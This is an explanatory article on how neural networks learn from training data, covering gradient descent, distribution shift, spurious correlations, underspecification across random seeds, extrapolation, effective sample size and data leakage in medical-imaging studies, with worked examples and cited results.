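# How trained neural networks depend on their training data, and how limited data teach them spurious patterns

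## What does a neural network take from its training data?

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another. For example, it might turn the brightness of every pixel in a photograph into the probability that the photograph shows a cow. Other networks might turn the air pressure at a few thousand points over Europe into the pressures six hours later, or codes for the words of a sentence into a probability for each word that could come next. The output depends on the input and on adjustable coefficients called weights, of which the largest networks have billions. During training, a computer estimates the weights from examples with known answers, called the training data. It changes the weights little by little until the function's outputs come close to those answers.

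A network's behaviour depends on what its training examples contain. If nearly every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, the network may learn to associate the label "cow" with grass, and nobody may notice until it fails to recognise a cow on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes image classifiers that failed in this way.

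### Units, layers and weights

A neural network is built from units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the products and an adjustable constant, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. One common function leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. With inputs 2 and 3, weights 0.5 and −1, and a constant of 1, the sum is 1 − 3 + 1 = −1, so the unit outputs 0. If the second weight were 0.5 instead, the sum would be 3.5, and the unit would output 3.5.

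Units sit in layers, and each layer works on the outputs of the layer before. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) describes the whole network as a composition of layer-wise operations. Without the nonlinear step, any stack of weighted sums would reduce to a single weighted sum, which can express only straight-line relations. The nonlinear step lets a large enough network approximate practically any function. The network's form therefore rules out very little, and the training examples must provide most of the constraints on which function it learns.

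### The loss, and one step of gradient descent

Training needs a measure of error. For an input xᵢ with correct answer yᵢ, a loss function ℓ gives a number that grows as the network's output f(xᵢ; w) moves away from yᵢ, where w stands for all the weights. The training loss is the average over the n examples:

L(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

The builders of a network want a low average loss over the whole population of cases. Statisticians call this average the risk, and the average over the training examples the empirical risk, according to *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*. Training minimises the empirical risk because nobody has data on the whole population.

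Gradient descent is the method that does the minimising, and a model with one weight is enough to show it. Let f(x) = wx predict how many degrees a pavement warms after x hours of sunshine. There are two examples: 1 hour and 3 degrees, 2 hours and 5 degrees. The loss is the squared error, and the weight starts at w = 1. The predictions are then 1 and 2, the errors −2 and −3, and the training loss (4 + 9)/2 = 6.5. The gradient is the slope of the loss as the weight changes:

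dL/dw = (1/n) Σᵢ 2(wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ = ½ [2(−2)(1) + 2(−3)(2)] = −8

A negative slope means that the loss falls as the weight rises. Each update subtracts the slope times a chosen step size from the weight. With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is 1 − 0.1 × (−8) = 1.8, and the loss drops to 1.7. Further updates give 2.2, then 2.4, and the weight settles at 2.6, where the loss is 0.1 and no small change to the weight lowers it.

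Training a real network applies the same arithmetic to every weight at once, usually with a gradient estimated from a small random batch of examples. According to *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), almost all training in deep learning uses small variants of gradient descent.

### Nothing in the procedure refers to causes or laws

Every quantity in the pavement update came from the two examples, the current weight or the step size, and none represents a cause or a law of physics. If we swap the columns so that the model predicts hours of sunshine from the warming of the pavement, the same procedure (with a smaller step) settles on a weight of about 0.38. Nothing in the arithmetic shows that warm pavements do not cause sunshine. The weights record whatever relations lower the loss on the given examples.

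*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that networks are extremely good at fitting conditional distributions (how probable each output is, given the input), but that a conditional distribution is not a causal structure. *A causation coefficient and taxonomy of correlation/causation relationships* (Brulé, 2017) gives an example, restated here with a switch and a lamp. A hidden coin toss decides whether the switch is on. In one system, the lamp lights whenever the switch and the coin disagree; in another, it never lights. As long as the coin controls the switch, the lamp stays off in both systems, so their records are identical and no training procedure could tell them apart, however many records it had. But if someone turns the switch on by hand, the lamp in the first system lights half the time.

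A network may still come to represent a law. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists three possible bases for an accurate prediction: a genuine causal structure, a stable correlation that nobody has explained, or an accidental regularity of the training data. We cannot tell from accuracy alone which of these a prediction rests on.

Planetary orbits are a good test of whether a network learns the law behind its data, because everyone agrees on that law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for solar systems outside the training set had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. They then trained it further to output gravitational forces and searched for the formula that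 best described its outputs. The formula changed from one sample of solar systems to the next and was never Newton's. A comparison model given the true masses, velocities and positions recovered the correct law every time.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to design choices. The earlier network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate bins and had to learn from the data which bins were neighbours. Liu's team used continuous coordinates and added noise to the past positions during training. With 100 past positions as input, the network's internal values encoded the parameters of an ellipse. With only the last two, they encoded the force almost exactly (R² of about 0.999, against about 0.9 for the longer input). But the ellipse version predicted orbits better, so anyone who wanted the law and chose by predictive accuracy would have chosen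 the wrong network. Finding the force among a network's internal values also does not establish that the network would apply it to a new task, which is what Vafa's team had tested. Still, it seems that a law can end up in the weights, though here that took a design choice by people who already had the law in mind.

### What a test set can reveal

A low training loss on its own is poor evidence that a network will do well on new cases, since a network with enough weights can reproduce the answers to its training examples. Practitioners therefore split their data at random into three parts. They use the training set to fit the weights and the validation set to make choices such as the number of layers or when to stop training. They hold back the test set until the end, then use it to estimate the error on new cases. If that error is well above the training error, the network has overfitted,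 meaning that it has fitted chance patterns in its training set.

Because the split is random, the test cases come from the training distribution, meaning the range and mix of cases that produced the training examples. The test score estimates the average loss under that distribution only. A kind of case that never occurs there contributes nothing to the average, so the network could be wrong on all such cases without changing the score. A test set can also miss rare cases. If a situation makes up one case in 10,000, a test set of 1,000 will contain no instance of it about nine times out of ten. Dive into Deep Learning mentions a face detector that did well on every benchmark but failed on close-ups in which the face filled the picture, a kind of image absent from its training data.

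Geirhos's team trained a simple three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing when the stars and moons appeared elsewhere, because it had learned to use location and ignore shape. At least three rules (shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller) correctly classify both the training pictures and new pictures with the same arrangement. The training data didn't determine which rule the network would learn, a problem called underspecification, and testing it on similar pictures couldn't show which one it had learned.

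### New cases and new conditions

A case is out-of-sample if it was not among the training examples, and out-of-distribution if it comes from a different distribution than they did. For a network trained on daytime photographs of roads, a new daytime photograph is only out-of-sample, while one taken at night is also out-of-distribution. "Tested on unseen data" usually means tested on new examples from the same distribution as the training data.

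Interpolation is prediction between conditions that the training data covered, and extrapolation is prediction beyond them. The pavement model interpolates when it predicts 3.9 degrees for an hour and a half of sunshine. For ten hours it predicts 26 degrees, and nothing in its two examples bears on whether a pavement goes on warming at a steady rate that long. (A real one loses heat faster as it gets hotter.)

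Distribution shift is any difference between the cases a network was trained on and those it meets in use. Writing p(x, y) for the probability of meeting input x together with answer y, the usual classification rests on two ways of splitting it:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y)

In covariate shift, the input distribution p(x) changes while the relation p(y | x) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. Pedestrians should still be labeled as pedestrians in the dark. The shift would not affect a network that had learned the relation exactly for every input, but training fits the network only where there are examples.

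In label shift, the frequencies of the answers, p(y), change, but each answer still goes with the same kinds of input. Disease is the standard example, since an illness produces the same symptoms whether it is common or rare. Suppose a network flags 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones. If half the patients are sick, as in its training data, 90% of those it flags are sick. In a population of 10,000 where only 1% are sick, the same network flags 90 of the 100 sick people and 990 of the 9,900 healthy ones, so only about one flag in twelve is correct.

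In concept shift, the relation p(y | x) changes. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of sorting news into local and world, where the correct category for an article depends on where the newspaper is. This kind of shift is the hardest to notice because the inputs may look exactly the same as before. In the textbook chapter's extreme example, every "cat" could be relabelled "dog" overnight, and unlabelled pictures would not show the change. No method can guarantee a good classifier without some assumption about how the old and new distributions relate.

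Real shifts tend to mix these kinds. A hospital that opens a clinic in another town may get both older patients and a different rate of disease. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes that critics have found it too narrow to assume only covariate shift or only label shift in common tasks.

### Two sources of spurious patterns

A spurious pattern is a relation between input and output that holds in the training data but not in the cases where the network will be used. The training loss contains no term that marks a relation as spurious. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) therefore conclude in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* that ordinary training will favour a misleading attribute if it correlates strongly with the answer and is easier to learn than the proper one. Such attributes get into the data in two different ways.

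Some patterns in training data are accidents of a small sample. Two unrelated quantities will show some correlation in any finite set of examples, typically around 1/√n for n independent examples, which is 0.2 for 25 examples and 0.01 for 10,000. Any one chance correlation shrinks as examples are added, but a large one is more likely to appear when there are many input variables. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) illustrates this with 60 observations of 800 and then 6,400 unrelated variables. The largest correlation with a given variable was higher among the 6,400.

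Independence matters because ten thousand temperature readings from one summer are closer to one example of a summer than to ten thousand examples. *Network Dependence Can Lead to Spurious Associations and Invalid Inference* (2019) studies this problem in data on people who influence one another, where a single large dataset can show a strong association that would average out to zero over repeated independent draws of the dataset.

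Other spurious patterns come from how the data were collected, and collecting more data the same way does not remove them. The textbook chapter gives a first-hand account of a start-up that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. The company had samples from patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it used university students as the healthy group. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet or alcohol consumption, without learning anything about the disease, and more samples from students would not have changed that.

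*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) describes two mechanisms behind such cases. In one, a hidden common cause influences both the answer and an irrelevant feature. The other is selection. If a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do, then horror will be associated with high scores in the data, regardless of how horror films score in general.

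Testing on a random split of the data can expose a pattern that arose by accident in the training sample, because the pattern is unlikely to recur in the held-out examples and relying on it causes errors there. A pattern that comes from how the data were collected is also present in the held-out examples, so relying on it raises the test score. More independent data can correct an accidental pattern, but the blood test needed different data, from healthy men of the patients' age. Geirhos's team found that patterns built in by the collection process rarely disappear just because a dataset gets larger.

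### The contrast with physics-based models

A physics-based model starts with equations that its builders fix in advance. In a climate model, the core equations express conservation of momentum, energy and mass, and *Differentiable Programming for Earth System Modeling* (2022) points out that modellers can construct this part essentially without observations of the climate. Modellers use observations for processes too small for the model's grid, such as many clouds. They represent these processes with simplified formulas and tune uncertain coefficients in them until the simulated climate resembles the observed one. In *Reduced Cloud Cover Errors in a Hybrid AI-Climate Model Through Equation Discovery* (2025), the first round of automatic tuning nearly halved one coefficient, from 80 to 41.71, based on simulations of a single day.

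A physics-based model therefore also takes something from data, and its tuned coefficients may suit past conditions better than future ones. According to *Earth System Modeling 2.0* (2017), tuning typically uses a minute fraction of the available observations, mostly averages over large areas and long periods. But training adjusts more of a neural network than tuning adjusts of a climate model. Climate modellers leave most coefficients alone, and tuning the rest does not change the conservation laws in the core equations. Training can change every weight in an ordinary network, and unless the designers build in energy conservation, the network conserves energy only as well as it has learned to from the examples. This is a particular concern for climate emulators, which are networks trained to reproduce a climate model's behaviour, once the climate moves away from the one in their training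 data.

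## Why do the training data leave part of a network's behaviour undetermined?

If two inputs always vary together in the training data, the data cannot show which of them the output depends on. Even a model with only two weights has this problem, and we can follow its training by hand.

### Two inputs that always move together

Suppose the correct answer is y = x₁ and the model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In every training example x₂ happens to equal x₁, so the prediction is (w₁ + w₂)x₁, which is correct whenever w₁ + w₂ = 1. The true weights (1, 0) fit the training data perfectly, but so do (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and infinitely many other pairs.

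Gradient descent ends at one of these pairs, and its starting point decides which. With squared error, the slope of the loss is the same for both weights:

dL/dw₁ = dL/dw₂ = 2(w₁ + w₂ − 1)m

where m is the average of x₁² over the training examples. Each update therefore moves both weights by the same amount, and the difference w₁ − w₂ never changes. From (0, 0), the weights rise together until they add up to 1, at (0.5, 0.5). From (0.8, −0.4), where the sum is 0.4, each weight rises by 0.3 and training ends at (1.1, −0.1). Both models have a training loss of zero. They also have a test loss of zero if the test cases come from the training distribution, because x₂ equals x₁ there too.

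If x₁ rises by 4 while x₂ stays the same, the correct answer rises by 4, but the first model predicts a rise of 2 and the second a rise of 4.4.

A million more examples with x₁ = x₂ would change neither model, since both already have zero error on all of them. A single example with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and the answer 1 would force w₁ to be 1 and therefore w₂ to be 0. Real measurements contain noise, so it would take several such examples, but a few in which x₁ and x₂ vary independently would still do more to determine the weights than any number in which they vary together. Carbon dioxide and sea temperature have risen together over the past century, so they are a real pair of inputs with this problem.

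Real inputs are more often nearly equal than exactly equal. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are typically about 1 in size and differ by about 0.1. The data now determine the weights, but only weakly. A model with weights (0.5, 0.5) makes a typical error of just 0.05, which noise in the answers can easily hide. Gradient descent also corrects the difference between the weights about 400 times more slowly than their sum, so if training stops early, the difference stays close to its initial value.

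D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, studied a case like this in genetics. They used linear models to predict the pressure inside a person's eye from genetic variants. Many variants nearly always occur together, so modellers sort them into clusters and keep one variant from each. The team built 1,000 models that kept different variants. All of them did about equally well on British people, the population that had supplied the training data. On people from other backgrounds, errors varied far more from model to model, and a model's rank in the first group was only weakly correlated with its rank in the second (a correlation of 0.135).

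The problem also arises in models whose equations are known exactly. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. A β of 0.3 with 10 infectious days gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does a β of 0.7 with 2 infectious days. Early case counts fit both equally well. But the standard equations predict that about 30% of the population will be infected at once at the peak in the first case, and under 5% in the second. D'Amour's team points out that epidemiologists deal with this by using other kinds of data, such as studies of how long patients carry the virus.

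### How the architecture and training method fill the gap

A neural network often has more weights than training examples, and then many settings of the weights can fit the examples perfectly. Training ends at one of them. Inductive bias is the tendency of an architecture and training method to prefer some of the solutions that fit over others. In the two-weight model, starting from zero creates a bias towards small weights. Training ends at (0.5, 0.5), which has the smallest sum of squares of any pair that fits, 0.5 compared with 1 for the true weights. This preference comes from the starting point, not from how y depends on x₁.

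A network's architecture can strongly affect what it learns from the same data. Geirhos and colleagues trained two networks on the 4,000 pictures of stars and moons from the previous section, in which position and shape both gave the right answer. The network already described was fully connected, with separate weights for every pixel, and it got only 51% of the pictures right when the shapes were in random positions. The other was a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere in the picture. This one then averaged the results over all positions, and it scored 100% on the same test because averaging discards most of the information about where a shape is.

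The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a plain-language account of the same work, concludes that there is no reason to expect the network to prefer shape over position. The training pictures gave no such reason, but the convolutional architecture did. The convolutional network's perfect score still does not prove that it learned shape. The moons were smaller than the stars in both the training and test pictures, so a network that measured the white area would also have scored 100%. Ruling that out would require pictures in which the sizes vary as well.

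A bias can help or hurt, depending on whether it suits the task. The convolutional design would be a poor choice for a task in which the right answer was a position. Another such bias is the preference for easily learned patterns, which *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) calls simplicity bias.

### Networks that differ only in their random seed

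A random number generator sets the starting weights of a real network. The generator's seed, an arbitrary number chosen by the programmer, usually also fixes the order of the training examples. To look for underspecification, D'Amour's team trained the same network several times, changing only the seed, and checked that the resulting networks did equally well on an ordinary test set. They then ran stress tests, which use inputs that differ from the training data in some way that matters in use.

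The image classification experiment used 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It also used 30 copies of BiT, a bigger network first trained on a separate collection of about 300 million images. The stress tests used corrupted ImageNet pictures and ObjectNet, which contains photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings and positions. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

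| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

Copies of ResNet-50 that scored almost the same on ordinary pictures had scores that varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated ones. The effect was much weaker for changes in brightness and for pictures from ObjectNet, so its size depends on the kind of shift. A copy's score on the ordinary test was a poor guide to its score on the corrupted pictures, so nobody could have reliably used the ordinary test to pick the copy that would do best on them. BiT was far more accurate on the corrupted pictures, but its copies still differed.

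The team also trained five copies of BERT, a language model with 340 million weights, and then trained each further with 20 different seeds to rate how similar two sentences are. The 100 models agreed with human ratings about equally well (correlations of 0.87 to 0.90). For the stress test, the team compared each model's ratings for pairs such as "a woman is walking" and "a doctor is walking" with its ratings when "man" replaced "woman". The gap between the two ratings had a correlation of 0.7 with the share of women in each profession in some models, but only 0.3 in others. More accurate models did not rely on gender much more than less accurate ones, so the task did not require relying on gender.

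Medical evidence supports the same conclusion, though on a smaller scale. The scores of ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. A sample as small as the 287 photographs from the new camera would make scores vary anyway, but the team tested for this and found the extra variation unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007).

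D'Amour's team distinguishes these results from failures in which the training data favour the wrong rule. One skin-cancer classifier relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks helped predict the diagnosis, so any network that minimised the training loss would have used them, whatever its seed. With underspecification, a network that behaves well in other settings may exist among the equally good solutions, but the training procedure cannot pick it out.

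Some variation between seeds is luck with a particular test set. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a classifier of small photographs 60,000 times and found that the best and worst runs differed in accuracy by 1.4 percentage points. He then split the test set in half. The runs in the top quarter on one half beat the average on the other half by just 0.02 points, so almost none of their advantage was real. But he found large, genuine differences between runs when the test data came from a different distribution than the training data. His result fits with D'Amour's, since networks can be equally good on the training distribution and still differ on other distributions.

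A recent experiment in speech recognition shows the contrast very clearly. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted a speech model with six seeds on 460 hours of recorded audiobooks. The share of words that the six versions got wrong differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on new audiobook recordings, but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings made by volunteers. The version that did best on audiobooks did worst on Common Voice. All six had started from identical weights, so the order of the examples probably caused most of the difference. (Switching off dropout, the other known source of randomness in training, left most of the variation in place.)

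In this experiment, the spread between seeds grew when the training data increased from 100 to 460 hours of similar, clean speech. It shrank at 960 hours, when the extra recordings were more varied, but did not disappear. We would expect this from the two-input example, although Ginjala and colleagues could not separate the effect of variety from that of quantity with statistical confidence.

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023), however, reports minimal variation between seeds for five kinds of model on three tabular datasets, even though the test cases came from a different distribution than the training data. But agreement between seeds does not prove that the data determined the answer. Every run of the two-weight model that starts near (0, 0) ends near (0.5, 0.5), so a hundred such runs would all give nearly the same wrong answer. D'Amour's team therefore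 treats variation between seeds as a conservative sign of underspecification, because a lack of variation does not rule it out.

Comparisons between models become less reliable if they ignore variation between seeds. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) examines claims that one medical-imaging model outperforms another. An earlier analysis had estimated that the chance of a false claim was above 5% in 86% of classification papers. In the 2025 paper's simulations, including variation between seeds increased the evidence needed to claim that one model was better.

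### What a network does far from its data

Where the training data place no constraint on a network, its output still follows a pattern, which comes largely from its units. Many networks use the units from the previous section that replace negative sums with zero, called ReLU units. Suppose we want a network to learn y = x² from three examples, with x = 0, 1 and 2. Two ReLU units are enough:

f(x) = max(0, x) + 2 max(0, x − 1)

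This gives 0, 1 and 4, a perfect fit. Above x = 1, both units have positive sums, so the output follows the straight line 3x − 2. At x = 10 the network predicts 28, but the correct answer is 100.

The same thing happens in larger networks. Along any ray from the origin, where all the inputs grow in proportion, each unit eventually stays either on or off, and from then on the output changes at a constant rate. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that this happens almost as soon as the input leaves the range of the training data. When they fitted straight lines to the networks' predictions just outside that range, R² was always above 0.99. They also proved that the slope settles to a constant, though only for two-layer networks with infinite width and infinitely small training steps. In experiments, they found the same pattern at other depths and widths.

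As a result, networks of this kind failed outside their training range on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. They could extend a linear function correctly only if the training data covered all directions from the origin. If one input stayed constant during training, or if some inputs took only positive values, the errors outside the training data were much larger.

This condition is stricter than the one in the two-input example, where one training example with x₁ ≠ x₂ determined the weights because the model was linear. A ReLU network can be nonlinear, so a correct slope in one direction does not guarantee a correct slope in another. Xu and colleagues connect this to spurious patterns. If camels appear only in deserts in a collection of photographs, no photograph shows a camel on grass, and the examples do not determine the network's output for that combination.

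Networks may behave differently on images than on a few numbers that grow along a ray. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested networks with high-dimensional inputs on eight datasets, including corrupted photographs and drawings of familiar objects. As the inputs became less like the training data, the outputs often drifted towards a constant. This constant was close to the best guess a model could make without seeing the input, which for squared error is the average of the training answers. The two findings seem compatible, since a corrupted photograph can be unfamiliar without having large pixel values. In both cases the network's behaviour is fairly predictable, but not necessarily correct.

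### Is every new input an extrapolation?

So far, extrapolation has meant prediction beyond the conditions the training data covered. Some researchers think this idea fails when there are many input variables. A common definition uses the convex hull of the training data, which is the set of all weighted averages of the training examples, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. With a single input variable, the hull is the range from the smallest training value to the largest. A prediction is an interpolation if the new input lies inside the hull and an extrapolation if it lies outside.

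When a network has many inputs, nearly every new point lies outside the convex hull of the training examples. A point is outside the hull if it is more extreme than every training example in even one direction, and high-dimensional space has a great many directions. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites a theorem for points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball. When d is large, a new point will probably lie inside the hull only if there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d training examples. For d = 100 that is roughly 11 trillion, and even a small photograph has thousands of dimensions.

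Balestriero and colleagues found the same problem in real data. They passed ImageNet pictures through a trained network, picked some of its 512 internal values at random, and checked how many test pictures lay inside the hull of the training pictures. The share was 90% with 10 values, 26% with 20, and 1% with 30. Since networks often do well on test pictures outside the hull, they conclude that being outside it does not indicate poor performance. If they are right, saying that networks fail when they extrapolate explains little about why they fail.

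One reply is that the hull should be measured in a space with fewer dimensions. *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (2022) compressed the values in a network's last hidden layer and found that most test cases then fell inside the hull. However, Balestriero's team had already shown that compression can make points appear to be inside the hull when they are not. No corner of a cube lies inside the hull of the other corners, but when the team flattened high-dimensional cubes onto a plane with eight standard methods, some corners appeared to be surrounded by others. The 2022 paper used a different compression method, so this criticism may not fully apply. More usefully, the paper found that closeness to the training data predicted accuracy better than being inside the hull did.

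But how close a new case is to the training data depends on which differences we count. The two models from the start of this section, with weights (0.5, 0.5) and (1.1, −0.1), give predictions that differ by 0.6(x₁ − x₂). Suppose the training values ran from 0 to 10. At x₁ = x₂ = 100, far outside the hull, both models correctly predict 100. At x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 1, both values are within the training range, but the models predict 3 and 5.4 when the answer is 5. The error depends on how far the new case differs from the training data in the direction in which those data never varied, and on whether the model's output changes in that direction.

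We could also add a thousand noise inputs that have no effect on y. Almost every new case would then lie outside the hull, but a model that gave the noise zero weight would predict exactly as before. So the hull argument refutes the idea that networks fail because inputs leave the hull, but not the narrower claim that predictions are unreliable when inputs change in ways that affect the output and that the training data did not cover.

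That narrower claim is harder to use, because it requires us to know which changes matter. With a few physical inputs, we can often work this out and check whether each input varied independently of the others in the training data. We usually can't do this with the pixels of a photograph, and may learn which changes matter only by testing the network on them.

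## How does a small training set produce patterns that are not real?

In the two-input example, the training data gave no evidence about which input mattered. A small training set can also give evidence for a relation that does not exist, through the chance correlations described in the first section. We can estimate the strength of the largest one from the number of examples and the number of irrelevant features (inputs unrelated to the answer).

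### The best of many chance correlations

Suppose a training set has n examples and p features, none of them related to the answer. The chance correlation between one feature and the answer follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. The probability of landing more than z standard deviations from the centre falls roughly as e^(−z²/2), so about p × e^(−z²/2) of the features will lie that far out. This number drops to one when z = √(2 ln p), where ln is the natural logarithm. The largest chance correlation is therefore about

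√(2 ln p / n)

With 10,000 features, this gives 0.30 for 200 examples and 0.03 for 20,000. The number of features matters much less than the number of examples because it enters through a logarithm. With 200 examples, going from 10,000 features to 100 million only raises the value from 0.30 to 0.43.

The derivation assumes that the examples are independent, that the features are independent of each other, and that extreme values are rare. It also requires n to be much larger than 2 ln p, since a correlation cannot exceed 1. *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (Fan, Shao and Zhou, 2015) proves a more exact version, which gives about 0.28 instead of 0.30. In the paper's simulations with 1,000 features, the result changed little when half of the features were strongly correlated with each other. *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017) points out that the largest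 correlation can get close to 1 if n stays fixed while features are added without limit.

If we add one real feature, whose true correlation with the answer is 0.2, it will not stand out in a set of 200 examples, because about 47 of the 10,000 irrelevant features will have a correlation stronger than 0.2 by chance. With 20,000 examples, practically none of them will.

Gradient descent is affected in a similar way, even though it doesn't pick out the best feature. If a linear model starts with all its weights at zero and the features have the same scale, the first update changes each weight in proportion to that feature's correlation with the answers in the training set. After this update, the model's outputs have a correlation of about 0.99 with the 200 training answers but less than 0.01 with the answers to new cases. Each training example helped to set all 10,000 weights, so its feature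 values match those weights slightly in thousands of places, and the small matches add up. For a new case, the matches are random and mostly cancel out.

Chance fits are much closer when features are combined. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis*, the source of the earlier simulation with 60 observations, also searched for the best combination of four variables among 6,400 unrelated ones. It describes the best four as practically indistinguishable from the variable they were meant to predict.

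Fan and colleagues analyzed gene activity in 90 people, using measurements from 47,292 probes that each record the activity of a gene. A standard method selected 25 probes to predict the activity of one gene, and the predictions had a correlation of 0.92 with the measured values. They argue that this correlation means little until we compare it with the best fit that 25 probes could achieve by chance. Even 25 unrelated probes picked at random would typically reach a correlation of about 0.53 once their coefficients had been fitted, and 89 such probes plus a constant would fit the data from all 90 people perfectly.

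### When many rows hold little information

The n in these formulas is the number of independent examples, which can be far smaller than the number of rows in the data file, as with the temperature readings from one summer. Monthly ocean temperatures have the same problem, since a warm month tends to follow another warm month.

The effective sample size is the number of independent values that would carry as much information as the actual ones. For an average, *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) derives it from the factor by which correlation inflates the variance:

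1 + 2[R(1) + R(2) + R(3) + …]

where R(k) is the correlation between values k steps apart. A common assumption, which the course notes *Accounting for Autocorrelation* use for climate data, is that the series is red noise: each value is a fraction r of the previous one plus fresh noise. Then R(k) = rᵏ, the sum in the brackets is r/(1 − r), and the factor becomes (1 + r)/(1 − r). The effective sample size is therefore n(1 − r)/(1 + r).

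For 36 years of monthly values with r = 0.9, the factor is 19, so the 432 values carry as much information as about 23 independent ones. Daily measurements would give about 13,000 values, but on the same assumption the correlation from one day to the next would be 0.9965, so the effective sample size would still be 23.

A correlation between two series needs a different formula. The formula in xskillscore, a software package for evaluating forecasts, replaces r with the product of the two series' r values. If both are 0.9, the product is 0.81 and 432 months count as about 45 independent ones. If we then search 100 unrelated series for the best predictor, the largest chance correlation is about 0.45, compared with about 0.15 if all 432 months were independent. If either series has r = 0, all 432 months count, so the loss occurs only when both series are persistent.

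*Pitfalls of Climate Network Construction* (2022) notes that the effective length of a climate series depends strongly on location, and that a series whose autocorrelation approaches 1 is essentially a single observation. Measurements from neighbouring places similarly repeat much of the same information, and *The effective number of spatial degrees of freedom of a time-varying field* (1999) discusses this parallel between time and space.

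Medical images have the same problem when many of them come from one patient. Suppose a dataset has 100 brain images from each of 200 people, and measurements from two images of the same person have a correlation of 0.5. The standard formula for grouped data divides the 20,000 images by 1 + 99 × 0.5, which gives an effective sample size of about 396. Even with a million images per person, it would not exceed 400. If all 200 people were scanned at one hospital, adding more patients from that hospital would not show how scans vary between hospitals.

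A random split into training and test sets does not reveal this problem if images of the same person end up in both. In *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification using 2D convolutional neural networks*, Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021) trained three networks to recognise Alzheimer's disease from flat slices of the brain scans of 200 people, half of whom had the disease. When they split the data by slice, the networks got 94% to 99% of the test slices right. When they kept all of each person's slices in the same set, accuracy fell to between 66% and 69%.

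The team then gave each person a random label, "patient" or "healthy", so the labels held no information about the disease. Accuracy was about 50%, as expected by chance, when they split the data by person, but still about 95% when they split it by slice. The networks had presumably learned to recognise individual brains and reproduce the label that went with each. With the true labels and the smallest dataset, of only 34 people, slice-level accuracy rose to its highest value, 99%, while person-level accuracy fell to between 54% and 57%.

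Yagis and colleagues list nine earlier studies that clearly split their data by slice and reported accuracies from 90% to almost 100%. The practice may still be common. *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer's Disease*, a recent review, found that about 31% of studies used slices or patches of scans. Few of those that fed them to convolutional networks reported splitting by person. Recordings of brain waves have the same problem. In *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, a network that diagnosed Alzheimer's disease scored 99.8% when short segments of the same person's recording could fall on both sides of the split.

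### Networks can fit pure noise

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed that the classical explanation for good performance on new data does not work for large neural networks. According to that explanation, if a model is too simple to fit noise but still fits the training examples, the pattern it found is probably real.

CIFAR10 is a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with 50,000 for training. Researchers replaced every training label with a random one and left the network and training settings unchanged. An Inception network (a convolutional design) with about 1.6 million weights still matched 100% of the training labels, and training took only slightly longer than with the true labels. On the test photographs it scored 9.78%, about the same as guessing. On ImageNet, a similar network fitted 95.2% of more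 than a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories. Networks could even fit random labels when the pictures were random noise.

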